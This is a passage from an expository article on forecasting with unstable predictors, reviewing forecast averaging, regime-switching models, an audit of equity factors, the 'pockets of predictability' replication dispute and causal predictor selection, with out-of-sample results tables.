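With b = 0.1 and R = 60, the best s is 0.375, which turns the expected loss of 0.0067 into an expected gain of 0.0038. But the best s depends on b, which the forecaster does not know.

Stock and Watson tested averaging forecasts on the same data in which few individual signals had lasted. For each country, they dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and averaged the rest. The table shows the relative MSFE for forecasts four quarters ahead, using all predictors.

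| Country | Consumer price inflation, 1971–84 | Consumer price inflation, 1985–99 | Industrial production, 1971–84 | Industrial production, 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| France | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Italy | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Japan | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| United Kingdom | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
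| United States | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Across all horizons, the averaged forecast of consumer price inflation beat the benchmark in 41 of 42 cases and tied in the other. For the GDP deflator, a broader price index, it beat the benchmark in 35 of 39 cases, and in the worst case its mean squared forecast error was 4% higher than the benchmark's. The cases overlap, but these results are still more consistent than those of single signals, which beat the benchmark in both periods only 11–13% of the time.

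US GDP growth was an exception. The averaged forecast using only asset prices had a relative MSFE of 0.76 in 1971–84 and 1.01 in 1985–99. Averaging did not recover the lost predictability, but its errors were much smaller than those of the term spread, which had a relative MSFE of 2.51 in the later period.

Averaging also helped less when every model shared a predictor. Stock and Watson tried models of output growth that each contained the term spread and one other variable. When the term spread predicted growth poorly, all the models' forecasts were inaccurate at the same time.

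Simple averages of forecasts are often more accurate than averages with estimated weights, even though weighting each forecast optimally could in theory do better. This is probably because estimating many weights adds the same kind of noise as estimating many coefficients.

Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that the forecasters share. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters averages the views of people who use different models and judgement, yet Rossi's comparison with actual data shows that its inflation forecasts were too low for most of the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. The survey also badly underestimated the 2007–09 recession.

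The evidence is weaker for stock returns. In the 81-country study, the averaged forecast's advantage in developed markets almost disappeared after 1990 under the standard estimation method.

### Regime-switching forecasts

A regime-switching model keeps separate coefficients for each regime and estimates which regime the market is in. A common version, the hidden Markov model, assumes a small number of states that nobody observes directly. Each state has its own typical returns and volatility, and fixed probabilities of moving to the other states. Forecasting takes three steps each day:

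1. Use yesterday's state probabilities and the probabilities of switching to estimate today's state probabilities.
2. Make a forecast with each state's coefficients and average the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.
3. When today's returns arrive, raise the probability of the states in which such returns were likely.

The method works only if the model can identify the state. Suppose the coefficient on X is 0.3 in one state and −0.3 in the other, and the model gives the true state a probability of p on average. The weighted coefficient is then 0.3(2p − 1) in size, and the gain in forecast accuracy is the square of that, which is 0.032 at p = 0.8 but only 0.0036 at p = 0.6. With 125 past days in each state, error in estimating the two coefficients removes about 0.0042 at p = 0.6, even if the forecaster knew every past state exactly. A model that is only 60% sure of the state would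 therefore do worse than the benchmark, although X is a strong signal in both states.

### An audit of six equity factors

Lee tested regime-switching forecasts on six equity factors. One was the return on the whole market above the risk-free rate. The other five (size, value, profitability, investment and momentum) were each the return on a portfolio that buys one type of stock and sells the opposite type. Lee tested all 30 directed pairs of factors in the US, Europe, Japan and the rest of developed Asia-Pacific.

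The audit began with a pair of factors from an earlier version of the paper, which had reported that the value factor (HML, cheap stocks minus expensive ones) predicted the size factor (SMB, small companies minus large ones) in a way that varied with the regime. Lee rebuilt the test so that each forecast used only earlier data. Over 3,774 days in 2010–24, adding the value factor made forecasts of the size factor worse, with or without regimes. The forecasts that included it were also worse than always predicting a return of zero. Lee could not reproduce the earlier result because the original code and data are unavailable.

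The wider test used data from before 2005 to train the models and data from 2005–09 to choose their settings. The models were then refitted each year from 2010. The test compared a model without regimes with two three-state hidden Markov models, one that assumed normally distributed returns and one that allowed for more extreme values.

In a regime model, a true Granger comparison has to remove the signal from both the equation and the estimate of the regime. If a forecaster deletes only the signal's lags from the equation, the model may still use the signal to estimate the regime. Lee measured the gain with the signal removed from both places and with only its lags removed. The two estimates had opposite signs in 42 of 240 comparisons for 2025–26, so a study that removes only the lags can reach a different conclusion about the same signal.

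With five model comparisons, four ways of weighting the days, 30 pairs and four regions, there were 2,400 results in each period.

| | 2010–24 | January 2025–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in which the signal helped | 1,064 | 1,003 |
| Intervals that excluded zero | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the estimated gain or loss | 0.00006 | 0.00016 |
| Median width of the interval | 0.0064 | 0.0182 |

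The signal helped in fewer than half the cases. For the US value-to-size relation, the estimated gains in the later period were negative in all five comparisons, ranging from −0.09% to −0.23% of the error from predicting zero.

The intervals are too wide to rule out useful signals. Lee divided each squared error by nine times the factor's pre-2005 variance and capped the result at 1, so that a few extreme days could not determine the outcome. On that scale, the median interval for 2025–26 has a half-width of about 8% of the variance, while a daily signal that explained 1% would be unusually strong. The intervals are wide partly because they have to hold for all 2,400 comparisons at once.

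Lee warned about this low power and measured it in simulations where the signal did help. With the same correction for 2,400 comparisons, the same method did not detect the gain from including the signal in the hidden Markov models in any of 300 simulated datasets. So the audit provides no evidence that the regime forecasts work, but it also provides very little evidence that the factors contain no information about each other.

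Another simulation shows how a regime model can fail even when the signal is informative. Y depended on a hidden state, either 1 or −1, that changed on 5% of days. The signal indicated the state, with a fixed probability of error. Lee generated 100 datasets for each error rate and compared a forecaster who knew the true model with two fitted hidden Markov models. The table gives the reduction in MSFE from using the signal when the noise in Y has a variance of 1.

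| Share of days when the signal is wrong | True model | Fitted, normal distribution | Fitted, extreme values allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.071 | −0.049 | −0.049 |
| 30% | 0.017 | −0.022 | −0.033 |

Both fitted models made worse forecasts with the signal than without it. One likely reason, based on a follow-up simulation, is that they treated the two-valued signal as if it followed a bell curve. In a simplified setting with a 10% error rate, using the correct distribution changed a loss of 0.059 into a gain of 0.064, close to the available gain of 0.068. At a 30% error rate, the correction made no clear difference. Real forecasters do not know the correct distribution, so their situation is closer to that of the fitted models.

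### Looking for periods when a signal works

Instead of modelling regimes, a forecaster can watch a signal's recent accuracy and use it only while it beats the benchmark. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, reported that US stock returns were predictable in short periods, or pockets, separated by long stretches with no predictability. They forecast daily returns from the ratio of dividends to prices, the Treasury bill rate, the term spread and recent volatility. The method has three steps:

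1. Fit each signal's coefficient on roughly the last two and a half years, giving recent days more weight.
2. For each past day, subtract the signal's squared error from that of the historical mean, and estimate from about a year of these differences whether the signal is currently more accurate.
3. Use the signal if it is, and the historical mean otherwise.

The code for the second step mistakenly averaged the differences on both sides of each date, so it used future returns to decide whether the market was in a pocket. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Pockets of Predictability*, found the error and reported that correcting it invalidated most of the study's conclusions. The thesis *Daily Returns Predictability* extended the data to 2024 and also found that classifying days in real time made the pockets shorter and more numerous, and returns within them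 less predictable.

The error mattered so much because a year of daily data is weak evidence of whether a signal works. Suppose a signal explains 0.1% of the variance of daily returns when it works and nothing when it doesn't, and the forecaster knows the coefficient. Over 250 days, the signal would beat the benchmark about 60% of the time if it worked and about 40% of the time if it didn't. A forecaster who used the signal only when it had beaten the benchmark over the past 250 days would therefore choose wrongly about two times in five. Looking at future returns removes much of that uncertainty.

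In *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) acknowledged the error but argued that the pockets may still exist and that a smoother forecast can find them in real time. Their new version shrinks each forecast to at most a third of its size, limits extreme forecasts and ignores pockets shorter than 21 trading days. It classified about 27–32% of days as pockets. Trading on the four individual signals produced annual alphas of 2.7% to 5.5% and Sharpe ratios of 0.48 to 0.71, compared with a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 for the historical mean.

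Shrinking a noisy forecast is reasonable, as the earlier example shows. But the researchers chose this version after the corrected method had failed, and they tested it on the same data.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, then varied nine choices in the new version, such as the amount of shrinkage and the shortest pocket allowed. Most of the resulting 19,440 variants did not forecast significantly better than the historical mean. They also changed one choice at a time in a strategy that averaged the four signals' forecasts and had an annual alpha of 4.51%.

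| Change to the method | Annual alpha |
|---|---|
| None | 4.51% |
| Fit a time trend when identifying pockets, as in the 2023 study | 1.65% |
| Shrink forecasts towards the historical mean instead of zero | 1.05% |

Farmer and colleagues had written that leaving out the time trend did not matter to their results. The share of variants that failed is harder to interpret, because the variants are not independent and the critics chose which options to include. Some of those options, such as dropping the limit on extreme forecasts, bring back noise that the new version was designed to remove.

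The results by period depend less on which variant is best. Median alphas were positive before 1990 but close to zero in 1990–2016 for almost every choice. In the later period, the typical Sharpe ratio was about 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.43 for holding the market. Even in the version that Farmer and colleagues preferred, no alpha was significant after 1990 after a cost of 0.10% per trade.

### Choosing predictors by cause

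The methods so far are designed for signals that may stop working. Another approach is to choose predictors that directly cause the target. These should keep working even when their own behavior changes, as long as nothing changes how the target responds to them.

Causal discovery algorithms try to find the direct causes of a variable from data. Some test which variables remain related after accounting for all the others, and others use features of the noise to infer the direction of an effect. Invariant causal prediction, proposed by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in 2016, relies on stability instead. The researcher divides the data into environments, such as different countries or periods, and tests every candidate set of predictors. A set passes if the variable being forecast has the same relation to it in every environment. The method keeps only the predictors that appear in every set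 that passes.

A true cause can predict an outcome less well than a variable that has no effect on it. Suppose Y depends on the previous value of a cause C with a coefficient of 0.1, and on the previous value of an unobserved driver D with a coefficient of 1. C and D are independent, and each has a variance of 1. A survey Z measures D with noise of variance 1 but has no effect on Y. Using C to forecast Y reduces the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 0.01, while using Z reduces it by 0.5.

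Z is less dependable because, like X in the earlier hidden-driver example, it helps only while it tracks the driver closely. If the noise in the survey rose to a variance of 5 and the forecaster kept the old coefficient, Z would raise the MSFE by 0.5. Even so, Z would beat C over the whole period as long as the survey was accurate slightly more than half the time. Using only causes as predictors avoids such failures but gives up most of the available accuracy.

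Nor does a causal relation guarantee a stable coefficient, since traders can remove the delay that makes a cause useful for forecasting.

*Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Oliveira, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested these ideas on monthly returns of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from 2000 to 2022. Each month, several algorithms chose predictors from more than 100 economic series using only past data, and a linear regression made the forecast. The researchers compared these algorithms with stepwise selection, which adds whichever predictor most reduces the in-sample error. They classed an ordinary Granger test with many variables as a causal method, although it tests only whether some series help predict another.

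The next table adds a forecast of zero, which the study did not report. Its error is calculated from the average return and Sharpe ratio the study gives for holding SPY, assuming the researchers annualised them in the usual way.

| Method | RMSE, normal periods | RMSE, crises | Sharpe ratio, normal periods | Sharpe ratio, crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise selection | 11.97 | 13.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
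| Granger test | 4.84 | 6.93 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Dynotears (causal discovery) | 4.62 | 6.64 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| VAR-LiNGAM (causal discovery, after grouping similar predictors) | 4.41 | 6.29 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Always forecasting zero | about 4.4 | about 6.4 | – | – |

The causal methods had about half the error of stepwise selection, and Dynotears chose nearly the same predictors each month. The study presents this as evidence that causal predictors are more robust. But the best causal method was about as accurate as forecasting zero, and the other two were worse. Stepwise selection was therefore a weak benchmark, and the causal methods may have been more accurate mainly because they used fewer predictors and overfitted less.

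The trading results do not clearly support the causal explanation either. The strategy bought SPY when the forecast was positive and shorted it when the forecast was negative, assuming no trading costs. In crises, the Granger test did best, while both causal discovery algorithms had lower Sharpe ratios than stepwise selection.

The version of invariant causal prediction designed for time series found no predictors. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that it rejects every set of predictors if something affects the return directly, as the 2008 financial crisis may have done. An empty result at least doesn't present unstable predictors as stable, but it gives a forecaster nothing to use. Another algorithm, PCMCI, took about two weeks to process 136 predictors over roughly 200 months, which makes it impractical to rerun every month.

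A looser version of the same idea is to rank signals by whether a language model rates their mechanism as plausible. In the Kalshi backtest, this did better than ranking by p-value, but only before trading costs and on about 70 trades.

### The out-of-sample record

No study compared all these methods on the same data, so the table cannot rank them precisely.

| Method | Out-of-sample test | Result |
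|---|---|---|
| Short windows and drifting coefficients | Small models of the postwar US economy | Often less accurate than constant coefficients |
| Averaging forecasts of the economy | Seven countries, 1971–99 | Usually beat the benchmark, in both periods |
| Averaging forecasts of stock returns | 57 countries, up to 2015 | Small gains, which mostly disappeared in developed markets after 1990 |
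| Regime switching | Six factors in four regions, 2010–26 | No detectable gain, but the test had little power |
| Pockets of predictability | US stock returns, up to 2016 | Gains depended on small choices, with median alphas near zero after 1990 |
| Causal selection | SPY, 2000–22 | Beat stepwise selection, but was no clear improvement on forecasting zero |

Averaging has the best record and requires the least estimation from the data. Methods based on regime switching or pockets of predictability require the forecaster to know when a signal works, which is harder to estimate than its average effect. Causal selection requires the forecaster to know why the signal works. But the strongest results for averaging come from economic data that end in 1999, so it may not beat today's benchmarks by as much.
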